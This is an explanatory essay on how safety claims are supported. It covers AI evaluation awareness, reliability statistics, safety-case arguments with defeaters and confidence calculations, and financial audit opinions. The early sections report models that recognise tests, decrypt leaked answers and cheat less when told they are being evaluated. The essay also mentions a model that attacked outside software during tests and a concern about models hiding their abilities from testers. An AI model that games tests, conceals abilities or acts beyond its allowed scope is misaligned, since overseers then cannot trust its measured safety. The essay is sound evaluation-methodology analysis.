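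Finally, test questions leak. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test that asks a model to find obscure facts online. The answers had spread to papers, blog posts and code sites, and in some cases the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers. Leaks inflate ability scores, and they can also inflate safety scores if a model learns to refuse the published prompts and little else. OpenAI checks for this by taking half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacking model that it kept out of training.

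### Models that recognise a test

Apollo found that Astra mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being evaluated to nearly the American level within a few months.

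A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which a judge model linked test awareness to a substantive choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

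In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the previous version's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used only one environment. But if the effect is real, the model looks better than it is in tests it recognises.

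In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models at OpenAI and found that all six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test did. The correct purpose and a false one shifted its performance in opposite directions. A model that misjudges what the testers want may therefore look less safe than it is.

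If the model behaves differently under test, running more trials doesn't help, because even 300,000 runs without a failure only give a precise estimate of how it behaves under test. More realistic tests should help, but even when OpenAI replayed real coding tasks, Astra showed signs of test awareness in 9.6 per cent of them, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic declined to publish full results from one set of tests because they were variants of just three scenarios and the model had recognised all three (quoted in Willison, 2025). That seems better than reporting zero failures, which could falsely reassure readers.

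### The 1993 arguments about extreme reliability

Even a perfectly realistic test would not be enough to support the most demanding claims. Aviation rules call for fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if software has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. A 50% chance of a billion more would require a billion hours of testing without failure, or about 114,000 years.

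Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in the same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait on average more than a million years for the first failure with a single copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the testing enough. Projecting from data on six real programs, Butler and Finelli estimated that the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

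AI developers can run far more trials than aircraft engineers could in 1993. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) accepts that faster computers have made very large tests feasible, and denies that Littlewood and Strigini ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Their concern has shifted to whether the test equipment and the judge of the results can be trusted. In AI testing, the judge is often another model. If it misses half of all failures at random, the upper limit on the failure rate only doubles. But if it can't recognise one kind of failure, the test puts no limit on how often that kind occurs.

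The best reply to the 1993 arguments is that engineers usually know more about a system than its test results. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of engineers who have examined a design and are 95 per cent confident that it contains no faults. If the system then runs for *n* hours without failing, it is likely to run for another 10*n* hours without failing.

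It is worth checking how much of this comes from the test. Let *θ* be the prior chance that the system has no faults, and *x* the chance that a faulty one would survive the test. If a faulty system fails at a constant rate, the chance of ten times as long again without failure is

[*θ* + (1 − *θ*)*x*¹¹] / [*θ* + (1 − *θ*)*x*]

With *θ* at 95 per cent, this is at least 96 per cent whatever the value of *x*. But it would have been at least 95 per cent without the test, so nearly all the assurance comes from examining the design. With *θ* at 50 per cent, the minimum falls to about 60 per cent.

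Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest building the claim in stages. A new system with few copies in service might need assurance for only 100,000 hours in its first year, which would take 10,000 hours of testing. Its record in service then supports the claim for the next year. They concede that early users bear more risk, but consider this acceptable because the estimated risk is tolerable from the start.

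This reply depends on a well-founded prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a good development record could supply one. Under their formula, a team that has succeeded on all of its last *n* projects has an expected (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of succeeding on the next, so ten successes still leave a one-in-twelve chance of failure. The problem is worse for AI. Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can currently understand a neural network well enough to be confident that it has no faults, and a developer that already knows of failures in its model has to set *θ* to zero. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding the AI with simpler components that engineers can check, and making the strong claim about the whole system.

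### Two figures that depend on the comparison

Driverless cars now have a long record in actual use, which avoids many of the problems with tests. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than Waymo estimated for comparable human drivers. The figure depends on which drivers count as comparable. If those drivers crash 20 per cent less often than Waymo estimated, the reduction is still 77.5 per cent.

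The record supports a much weaker claim about deaths. Bloomfield and Rushby put the American rate at a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. Even 270 million miles without a fatal accident would support an upper limit of only 11 per billion, about the same as the rate for human drivers.

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives a "hallucination rate" of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. This means that, of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, it guessed on 59 per cent instead of admitting that it didn't know. A reader could easily mistake the denominator and think that 59 per cent of the model's answers are false.

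A model can score worse on this measure while giving fewer wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets 6 wrong and declines 4, for a rate of 60 per cent. Another answers 40 correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 48. Its rate is 20 per cent, although it gave twice as many wrong answers.

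## Confidence in a safety case

A developer needs an argument to get from a test score to "safe to release". A safety case sets out that argument step by step so that others can look for weak steps. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer might do this for hacking, starting from the claim "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk".

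### From the top claim to the evidence

The template uses a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence, which sets out a safety case as a tree with the broadest claim at the top, evidence at the bottom and arguments joining each level to the next. Some arguments split a claim into parts, and others replace it with a similar claim that is easier to test.

Here the top claim splits into two subclaims. The first is that the system, even with its safeguards off, would not make attackers who use conventional methods more capable in any realistic setting. The second is that it "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks". Together they cover all attacks, because every attack is either conventional or novel.

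To support the first subclaim, the developer works down to something it can measure:

1. It picks the easiest ways to cause harm, such as helping a technical person with no hacking expertise to find weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. If the system can't help even there, harder attacks are less of a worry.
2. It decides what counts as help. In the template, the system must not raise that person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
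3. It chooses hacking exercises to stand in for the real attack, and finds out how well apprentices do on them.
4. It runs the model on the exercises and compares the scores.

Anyone with the test logs can check whether the model scored higher than an apprentice. Every higher claim in the argument needs a further premise, called a side-claim. One is that the exercises predict success in real attacks, and another is that the testers elicited the model's best performance. The template assumes some of its side-claims without supporting them.

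The main alternative, Goal Structuring Notation, has separate boxes for context, assumptions and justifications. A context box might limit the case to version 4.1 of a chatbot, offered only through the company's website. These boxes contain much of a claim's scope, so a press release that quotes only the top claim makes it look broader than it is. Such limits can matter a great deal because a company can switch off a model on its own servers but can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

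The word "unacceptable" is deliberately vague. Goemans and colleagues thought attaching a numerical risk threshold to test results would suggest a rigour nobody could achieve. They also leave it to others to decide how much risk is acceptable, so a reader of the finished case would still need to find out who decided and what level they chose.

Feakins and colleagues object that the template gives no argument connecting its evidence to its second subclaim. The evidence is that the company monitors for new kinds of attack, has a procedure for revising the safety case, and can take the model offline in an emergency. The objection seems right, and the wording of the subclaim makes the problem worse. Monitoring could limit the damage from a novel attack, but it can't show that there is "no risk" of one. The evidence would better support a claim that the company will notice such an attack and respond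 within a stated time.

The template is also an inability argument, meant to show that the model can't do the harmful thing at all. That was a reasonable choice in 2024. A developer would struggle to make the same case for GPT-6 Astra, which attacked outside software projects during some of its tests. The developer would probably have to argue for control (the safeguards hold) or trustworthiness (the model could do harm but won't). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* likewise separates capability-based claims from constraint-based and assertion-based ones, though it allows for real cases that mix them. It also points out that developers discover an AI system's capabilities after training, so the right kind of claim can change after someone has started writing the case.

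### Raising and answering a defeater

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues rewrote the weak branch of the template as an exercise. In their version, the company needs at most seven days to respond to a new kind of attack: one to detect it, five to revise the safety case and one to take the model offline. They include a side-claim that these stages follow each other without delay.

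Three kinds of defeater can challenge this argument. A rebutting defeater directly contradicts a claim, such as evidence that real intrusions have gone unnoticed for far longer than a day. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as incomplete records of the emergency drill. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, even if it is accurate. For example, the drill may have gone perfectly, but executives might ignore the procedure when a real shutdown would cost them money.

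Until somebody resolves a defeater, the claim it attacks counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. If investigators refute the defeater, the case stands. If they confirm it, the developer has to change the system or the case. When nobody can remove a small doubt, the developer can accept it as a residual doubt after assessing the risk. Small doubts can add up, so ten minor warnings from a code-checking program might be tolerable and a hundred might not.

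This last option works badly for novel attacks. To accept a residual doubt about detection, the developer has to estimate how likely an undetected attack is and how much harm it would do. But the developer relied on monitoring because it couldn't foresee what novel attacks would look like. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, but they don't work out what an argument based on resilience would be.

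A reviewer also needs to know which doubts people raised and how the developer answered them. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) found that developers usually document this poorly. Drawing on 46 papers, it proposes a standard record with 16 criteria, covering who raised the doubt, which version and component it concerns, why it matters, what the developer did about it, what risk remains and what would reopen the question. The record also keeps rejected challenges, which an auditor can't recover from the finished case. So far, Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on only two case studies of their own and haven't run a user study.

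### The standard that Assurance 2.0 sets

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method sets a demanding standard for deciding when to stop looking for defeaters. The case must be indefeasible, meaning its authors have considered and countered every credible doubt so thoroughly that they are confident none remains that could change the decision. Some doubts may remain if they are known and too small to matter.

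In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) also want every step to be deductive, so that the subclaims and the side-claim together guarantee the claim above them. If they only "strongly suggest" that claim, a premise is missing, and the gap may hide a safety flaw. For example, an argument that deals with hazards one at a time needs a side-claim that the list is complete and that combinations of hazards are covered.

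A team needs assumptions to get from what it measured to a useful conclusion. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes, but had data only from those that returned. These had more bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage than in the engines. That would favour armouring the fuselage only if the lost planes had been hit in the same places. Planes hit in the engine had tended not to come back, so the engines needed the armour.

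Evidence can also agree with a claim and still do little to support it. One measure of its weight, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing used in wartime codebreaking, compares how likely the evidence *E* is if the claim *C* is true with how likely it is if *C* is false:

log [*P*(*E* | *C*) / *P*(*E* | not *C*)]

In the earlier example, *C* is the claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability. A clean test result has a ratio of 20 if the test would catch the ability 95 per cent of the time, but only 2 if it would catch it half the time. More tests of the same kind usually add less than evidence of a different kind, because after one clean result a second is likely even if the model has the ability.

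Bloomfield and Rushby say that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how the system works. They wrote the paper mainly for conventional systems such as flight controls, and it's doubtful that any frontier model could meet this standard today.

### Combining confidence with the stated risk

Some claims state both a probability and the writer's confidence in it. The manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020) gives the example "95% confidence that the reliability is better than three nines", where "three nines" means 99.9 per cent.

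A developer can trade one against the other. It can claim that its system poses no cyber risk, which few people will believe, or that the chance of harm above a stated sum is no more than some percentage, which it may be able to defend better. The reader needs both numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, combine them like this:

overall risk = *P* × (risk if the case is right) + (1 − *P*) × (risk if the case is wrong)

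where *P* is confidence in the case. Suppose a case puts the yearly chance of a disaster at one in 10,000. A reader is 95 per cent confident in the case and thinks the chance would be one in 100 if the case were wrong. The overall risk is then about six in 10,000, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the possibility that the case is wrong. If the developer improved its claim to one in a million without making the case any more convincing, the overall risk would only fall to about five in 10,000.

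### Why 95 per cent at the top needs 99.3 per cent below

The seven-day branch has seven components: three claims that rest directly on evidence, a side-claim for each, and a side-claim that joins them. Barrett and colleagues gave each component a made-up confidence level, such as 60 per cent for detecting attacks within a day and 80 per cent for shutting down within a day. They then combined the levels in the two ways Assurance 2.0 offered at the time.

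The product method multiplies the confidence levels, assuming the components are independent. The result was about 20 per cent. The sum-of-doubts method subtracts each confidence level from 100 per cent to get the doubt, adds up the doubts, and subtracts the total from 100 per cent. This gives a minimum for the overall confidence that holds even if the components are not independent. The doubts came to more than 100 per cent, so the minimum was zero.

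They next asked how high the confidence in each component, *p*, would have to be for 95 per cent at the top:

- Product: *p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 0.9927
- Sum of doubts: 1 − 7(1 − *p*) = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 0.9929

Both come to about 99.3 per cent, and the branch is only a fragment of one part of a full safety case. With 50 components at 99.3 per cent confidence each, the product falls to about 70 per cent. Keeping the product at 95 per cent would require about 99.9 per cent confidence in each component. It is hard to see how anyone could be even 99.3 per cent sure that a company's executives would shut down their main product within a day.

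The calculation measures how well this argument supports the top claim, and a better argument might support it more strongly. A low result therefore doesn't mean that the claim is probably false. If detection took two days and revision only three, the company would still meet its seven-day limit, although one subclaim had failed.

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use. Both give very low figures for large arguments and mostly leave out how the subclaims relate to each other. In their new method, the calculation depends on that relationship. The table uses their example of three subclaims with confidence of 90, 85 and 80 per cent.

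| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the claim above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All must hold, relationship unknown | Subtract the sum of the doubts | At least 55% |
| All must hold, independent | Multiply | 61% |
| Each depends on the ones before | Multiply, using 89% and 95% for the second and third, given that the earlier ones hold | 76% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the concerns | Average | 85% |
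| One covers everything the others cover | Take the highest | 90% |
| Independent checks on the same concerns | Multiply the doubts and subtract | 99.7% |

The choice of row matters more than any likely error in the three inputs. But choosing a different row doesn't fix the seven-day branch. Bloomfield and Rushby reworked that branch and decided that each stage depends on the ones before it. The original confidence levels already reflected this dependence, so multiplying them was correct.

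### A panel of language models

To supply the confidence levels, Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Their experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. The rounds ended when the estimates were close enough together or after the fifth, and the final average gave more weight to copies that had changed their answers least.

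On 100 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on the Metaculus website, who may have had more recent information. The researchers then asked it how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold up. Seven answers fell between 62 and 73 per cent. The eighth was 19 per cent, for the defeater in which a model schemes to hide its abilities from testers who fine-tune it. Repeating the exercise ten times gave similar answers, with a spread of 4 to 7 percentage points.

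That consistency shows only that the procedure is repeatable. Fifty copies of one model share the same training and blind spots, whatever job titles they have. The panel gave almost the same number to very different worries, from undisclosed attacks to commercial pressure on testers, so it may not have distinguished much between them. Nobody knows the right answers for the defeaters, so success on questions about public events may not carry over to them. Giving more weight to steady answers could reward stubbornness. A newer model would know more but have most of the same problems. Barrett and colleagues themselves suggest adding human experts to the panel.

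### Should anyone attach numbers?

Ordinary safety cases treat each claim as either established or not, a fault that Goemans and colleagues concede in their own. Attaching a probability to each premise would show the reader where the doubt lies and help a developer decide what to work on. In the seven-day branch, Barrett and colleagues suppose that refuting the defeater about detection would raise one component from 60 to 85 per cent, and refuting the one about executives would raise another from 80 to 90. Refuting the first would multiply confidence in the branch by about 1.4 and refuting the second by about 1.1, so detection is the better place to start if the two take similar work.

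The strongest criticism of these methods comes from Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, who examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence. They altered the proponents' own examples and got implausible results from all 12 methods. In one example, they cut confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9 per cent to 0.01 per cent, but confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90 to 86 per cent. In others, one very weak subclaim among 19 strong ones barely affected the result. With averaging, splitting a strong subclaim into parts can raise overall confidence. If one subclaim is at 95 per cent and another at 50, the average is 72.5, but dividing the stronger one into ten pieces at 95 per cent each raises it to 90.9. Graydon and Holloway also objected that proponents usually illustrated their methods with examples instead of testing them in experiments or against historical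 cases.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 requires checking the logic before calculating anything. Reviewers would reject a case with a nearly worthless hazard list, so nobody would calculate a number for it. Bloomfield and Rushby call the ten-piece example contrived because dividing up a body of evidence should also lower confidence in each piece.

This answers the extreme examples. It is less convincing for a subclaim at, say, 70 per cent, which reviewers might accept and an average might then hide. The new method can also give odd results. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and a separate analysis gives 90. If the two are independent, the combined figure is 99.5 per cent. They then multiply this by 90 per cent, their confidence that the two checks are adequate and independent, and get 89.5.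 Adding the second check has lowered the result, although even two completely overlapping checks should leave it at 95. They also defend the method with argument and examples, so the complaint about missing experiments still stands.

Of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 13 took a negative view of quantitative methods and one took a positive view. The paper also describes a simpler score, the number of defeaters a team has resolved out of the total it found, such as 8 out of 10. This avoids invented probabilities, but a team that stops looking after finding two defeaters and resolves both gets a perfect score.

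In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) say that no single measurement can capture confidence, and they recommend their confidence calculations mainly for comparing arguments and finding weak points. A developer can reasonably use them that way in private. Publishing "we are 95 per cent confident that the model is safe" based on such a calculation would be misleading, since most readers would take the figure for a measurement.

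### Integrity levels

Aviation and other industries often avoid the calculation by using integrity levels. The more harm a failure could do, the higher the level, and the more work the developer has to do to assure the system.

| Standard | Covers | Levels, strictest first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DO-178C | Aircraft software | A to E |
| IEC 61508 | Programmable electronic systems | 4 to 1 |
| ISO 26262 | Cars | D to A |

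DO-178C requires software at level A, the most critical level, to meet 71 objectives. Levels A to C require both high-level and detailed requirements, whereas level D requires only high-level ones. "We developed this software to level A" therefore describes the work done, somewhat as an auditor's level of assurance depends on the checks performed. Engineers treat it as an indirect claim about how rarely the software will fail.

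Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to check that its software met the requirements. The software-related crashes came from bad requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the designers hadn't dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. So even a good integrity level supports a narrower claim than "safe", namely that the software meets its requirements.

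Frontier AI has no equivalent standard, and writing one now would not supply the missing experience. Engineers can't trace how a neural network meets its specification, and the developer of a general-purpose model often can't list the hazards because it doesn't know where customers will use the model. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which look similar, rank how dangerous a model's abilities are, and no long record links each level to a rate of failure.

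### Arguing towards a known conclusion

People who write a safety case usually know what it is supposed to conclude. In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan, with 14 people on board. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites the official review of the loss as a warning that a safety case can decline into paperwork. Charles Haddon-Cave, who wrote the review, found that the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades.

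Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to safety cases in general, arguing that engineers who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to notice the evidence that it is and overlook the rest. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, acknowledge her point that there is little robust evidence that such cases work as a form of regulation. Industries have mostly adopted them because they seem sensible.

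The usual safeguard is to have other people try to break the case. Barrett and colleagues propose that the team first attack its own argument, then give it to colleagues who didn't write it, and finally to outsiders. They compare this to a trial, where the defence lawyer is openly partisan and a prosecutor argues the other side. Outside review has worked at least once when the stakes were high, when reviewers of a missile defence system found that it could launch by accident. One of the people involved partly credited the reviewers' not expecting the system to be safe.

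The comparison with a trial leaves out the judge. An AI developer often controls the evidence, chooses the challengers and decides whether to release the model. Outside challengers can still find defeaters, but they can't make the developer treat one as fatal. It would help if they could publish the defeaters they think remain unanswered.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if very powerful AI arrives soon. He also thinks that aiming for such cases has bad "epistemic effects", and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case consists of collecting evidence about risks, starting when development begins. That is a fair defence of the method, but companies would still be short of time if very powerful AI arrived soon.

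Bloomfield and Rushby give other reasons to share his pessimism. They say that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that everyday techniques don't scale up to provide it. Yet the AI safety frameworks they examined in 2024 relied on weak methods, such as having testers try to make the model misbehave (red-teaming) and then adjusting the model. A company that relies on such methods can still publish a useful safety case if it lists the premises it couldn't support and the doubts it chose to accept. It would then have to weaken the top claim to match.

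## Opinions in financial auditing

Financial auditors also have to match a conclusion to their evidence, but after checking a company's accounts, they choose from a few standard opinions. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets the wording of these opinions in its International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which many countries use or adapt. The revised version of the main standard, ISA 700, has applied to periods ending on or after 15 December 2016 and appears in IAASB's *Reporting on Audited Financial Statements* (2015).

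### What each phrase asserts

A clean opinion begins, "In our opinion, the accompanying financial statements present fairly, in all material respects," and then names the company's financial position, results and cash flows, the dates covered, and the accounting rules the company followed.

"In our opinion" marks a professional judgement that the auditor can give only with enough evidence for reasonable assurance, which is a high but not absolute level of assurance. Because of this requirement, the phrase isn't a hedge the way "we think" might be.

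An auditor who writes that the accounts "present fairly" the company's finances is claiming more than that the company followed the rules. The IAASB treats "give a true and fair view" as equivalent. Under some accounting frameworks, managers may have to disclose more than the rules require, or in extremely rare cases depart from a rule, to give a fair picture. Other frameworks require only compliance, so the auditor writes that the accounts "are prepared" in accordance with the framework, and normally doesn't have to judge whether they give a fair picture.

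"In all material respects" leaves room for small errors.

An audit opinion names the framework the auditor compared the accounts with, such as International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). The IAASB allows a company to name a framework only if its accounts meet every requirement in force for the period, and warns that a softer phrase such as "in substantial compliance" with IFRS may mislead.

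### A small example of materiality

An error is material if, alone or together with other errors, it could reasonably influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts.

Suppose a company reports a pre-tax profit of £10 million, and its auditor decides that errors totalling more than £500,000 would matter. (Five per cent of profit is a common starting point, which auditors adjust to the company.) The auditor finds three errors:

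- £220,000 of sales that the company recorded too early
- £170,000 of unpaid bills that it left out
- £140,000 of excess value on its stock

Each error is well below the threshold, but all three inflate profit, by £530,000 in total. If the company corrects none of them, the auditor can't give a clean opinion. If it corrects only the stock error, the remaining £390,000 is below the threshold and the auditor can probably give a clean opinion, although both sides know that the profit figure is wrong.

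Whether an error is material depends on more than its size. A single £150,000 error could be material if the company's bank can demand its money back when profit falls below £9.9 million. The auditor also looks for bias, for example when managers correct the errors that lowered profit and leave the ones that raised it.

ISA 700 requires the report to explain what "material" means but does not require it to give the threshold. A reader of this company's report might therefore not know whether the threshold was £500,000 or £50,000.

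### Reasonable and limited assurance

IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised), Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews* (2013) covers assurance on subjects other than past financial results, such as a company's sustainability record or its compliance with a law. It allows two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk, does less work, and reports only whether anything suggested a material misstatement.

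| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sample wording | "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law" | "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" it broke XYZ law in a material way |
| Typical work | More testing of controls and more evidence from outside sources | More questions to staff and comparison of trends, with fewer items examined |
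| Summary of the work | Usually shorter | Usually longer, and may list checks the auditor left out |

The risk of a wrong conclusion has up to three parts: a material error arises, the company's controls miss it, and the auditor misses it too. Textbooks often multiply the three. With illustrative chances of 50, 40 and 10 per cent, there is a 2 per cent chance that an error arises and goes undetected. Lighter checks that miss 40 per cent of errors would raise this to 8 per cent. The IAASB treats these risks as a matter of judgement more than precise measurement, so neither level of assurance has an agreed percentage. "Reasonable assurance" doesn't mean the 95 per cent confidence of a statistical test.

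The strength of "nothing has come to our attention", like that of "no evidence of", depends on how hard somebody looked. The standard addresses this weakness by requiring the auditor to summarise the work in enough detail for readers to judge it. The auditor must also investigate anything suspicious until it proves either unlikely to be material or a real misstatement.

Limited assurance covers a wide range, from "clearly more than inconsequential" to just below reasonable assurance. Yet every limited assurance report must state that its level is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance, which understates the assurance provided by work near the top of the range.

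Readers may not respond to the difference between reasonable and limited assurance. In an experiment reported in *Assurance of Sustainability Reports* (Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart, 2009), adding an assurance statement made readers consider the sustainability information more reliable, but the level of assurance had no significant effect by itself. Readers placed more confidence in reasonable assurance when it came from a leading accounting firm instead of a specialist consultant. The experiment doesn't prove that the wording confused readers, since some may have understood the two levels and not cared. But a company choosing between them might reasonably conclude that limited assurance, which is cheaper, would impress readers about as much.

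### Suitable criteria

An auditor can't give either level of assurance without suitable criteria, which are the benchmarks for judging the subject. The IAASB requires these criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the report's intended users must have access to them.

Companies can measure customer satisfaction in different ways. One might count the complaints it resolved to the customer's satisfaction, and another the customers who bought again within three months. Both could report accurate figures and still give quite different impressions of how happy their customers are. An auditor therefore can't confirm the claim "our customers are satisfied" until somebody chooses a measure, and the same is true of "our AI model is safe".

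Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, so an auditor can't solve the problem of a vague claim by offering limited assurance instead. If suitable criteria exist for only one part of the subject, the auditor can examine that part, but may need to make clear that the conclusion doesn't cover the whole.

### The four outcomes

An auditor who has enough evidence and finds no material misstatement gives an unmodified, or clean, opinion. The invented company could get a clean opinion after correcting its stock figure.

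IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report* sets out three other outcomes. The choice depends on whether the auditor found a misstatement or lacked evidence, and on whether the problem is pervasive. A problem is pervasive if it isn't confined to particular items, if it affects a substantial proportion of the accounts, or if it concerns a disclosure that is fundamental to understanding them. The examples in the table come from the standard's model reports.

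| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The accounts are misstated | **Qualified opinion:** the company valued its stock at cost, although it would sell for less | **Adverse opinion:** a group left a newly acquired subsidiary out of its combined accounts |
| The auditor lacks evidence | **Qualified opinion:** the auditor couldn't see the records of a foreign company in which the client had invested | **Disclaimer of opinion:** the auditor couldn't examine a joint venture worth over 90 per cent of the client's net assets |

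In both examples in the bottom row, the auditor was denied access to another company. The outcomes differ because the accounts depended on that company to different degrees.

A qualified opinion is a clean opinion with an exception. If the accounts are misstated, the auditor writes "except for the effects of" the misstatement. If evidence is missing, the auditor writes "except for the possible effects of" the missing evidence, where "possible" shows that the auditor doesn't know whether there is an error. The IAASB rules out "subject to" as not "sufficiently clear or forceful". In an adverse opinion, the auditor states that the accounts "do not present fairly" the company's position. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion and must write "we were engaged to audit" the accounts instead of "we have audited" them.

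The standard also stops auditors from softening an adverse opinion or a disclaimer. An auditor who gives either one on the accounts as a whole can't give a clean opinion on part of them under the same accounting rules. The auditor must still describe any other known problem that would have changed the opinion by itself, so a large problem doesn't keep smaller ones out of the report.

Sometimes a company's managers block the auditor, for example by refusing to let anyone watch the stock count. The auditor asks them to relent, then looks for the evidence elsewhere. If that fails and the possible effects on the financial statements are pervasive, the auditor must resign if practicable, or disclaim an opinion if not. A company therefore can't get a clean opinion by withholding evidence that matters.

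### Going concern

Accounts normally assume that the company is a going concern, meaning that it will stay in business long enough to use its assets and pay its debts in the ordinary way. The auditor judges whether this assumption is appropriate and looks for any "material uncertainty" that casts significant doubt on the company's survival, such as a loan it may not be able to refinance.

If there is a material uncertainty about whether the company can continue as a going concern and the accounts disclose it adequately, the opinion stays clean, but the auditor adds a section headed "Material Uncertainty Related to Going Concern". The clean opinion is easy to misread, because even a company close to collapse can receive one if its accounts disclose the danger. If the disclosure is inadequate, the opinion becomes qualified or adverse. If the going-concern assumption is itself inappropriate,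 the opinion must be adverse.

These rules will soon change, because IAASB's *ISA 570 (Revised 2024), Going Concern* (2025) applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. In early December 2026, auditors still work under the older version, except where a country allows early adoption, as Ireland does in IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 570*. For a company whose financial year starts in January, the new wording will first be required in the audit report for 2027.

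Two other changes take effect for periods beginning on the same date. IAASB's *Narrow Scope Amendments to the ISQMs, ISAs, and ISRE 2400 (Revised)* (2025) extends some rules for "listed" companies to a broader group of "publicly traded" ones. The second change, according to the consultancy Protiviti (2025), is ISSA 5000, a separate standard for assurance on sustainability information.

Under the new ISA 570, nearly every auditor's report will have a going-concern section, even for healthy companies. IAASB's *Reporting Going Concern Matters in the Auditor’s Report* (2025) contains the required statements. If the auditor finds no going-concern problem, they will state that the going-concern assumption is appropriate, that the audit has identified no material uncertainty, and that these conclusions are based on evidence up to the date of the report and are "not a guarantee" of the company's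 survival.

The wording "we identified none" is careful because it is a weaker claim than "there is none". But the IAASB staff also suggest an optional subtitle, "No Material Uncertainty Related to Going Concern", which makes the stronger claim, and many readers will see only the subtitle.

For listed companies, the auditor will also have to describe close going-concern decisions. Suppose sales are falling, but a turnaround plan is showing some success and managers conclude that no material uncertainty exists. The auditor will have to explain how it evaluated their assessment. At present, a reader might not learn from the going-concern wording that the decision was close.

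### Key audit matters

Auditors of listed companies also describe key audit matters, the issues that were most significant in the audit. (American standards have a similar category, critical audit matters.) A typical key audit matter is the value of complex financial instruments that rarely trade. The auditor explains why the issue mattered and how the audit dealt with it, perhaps by bringing in a valuation expert.

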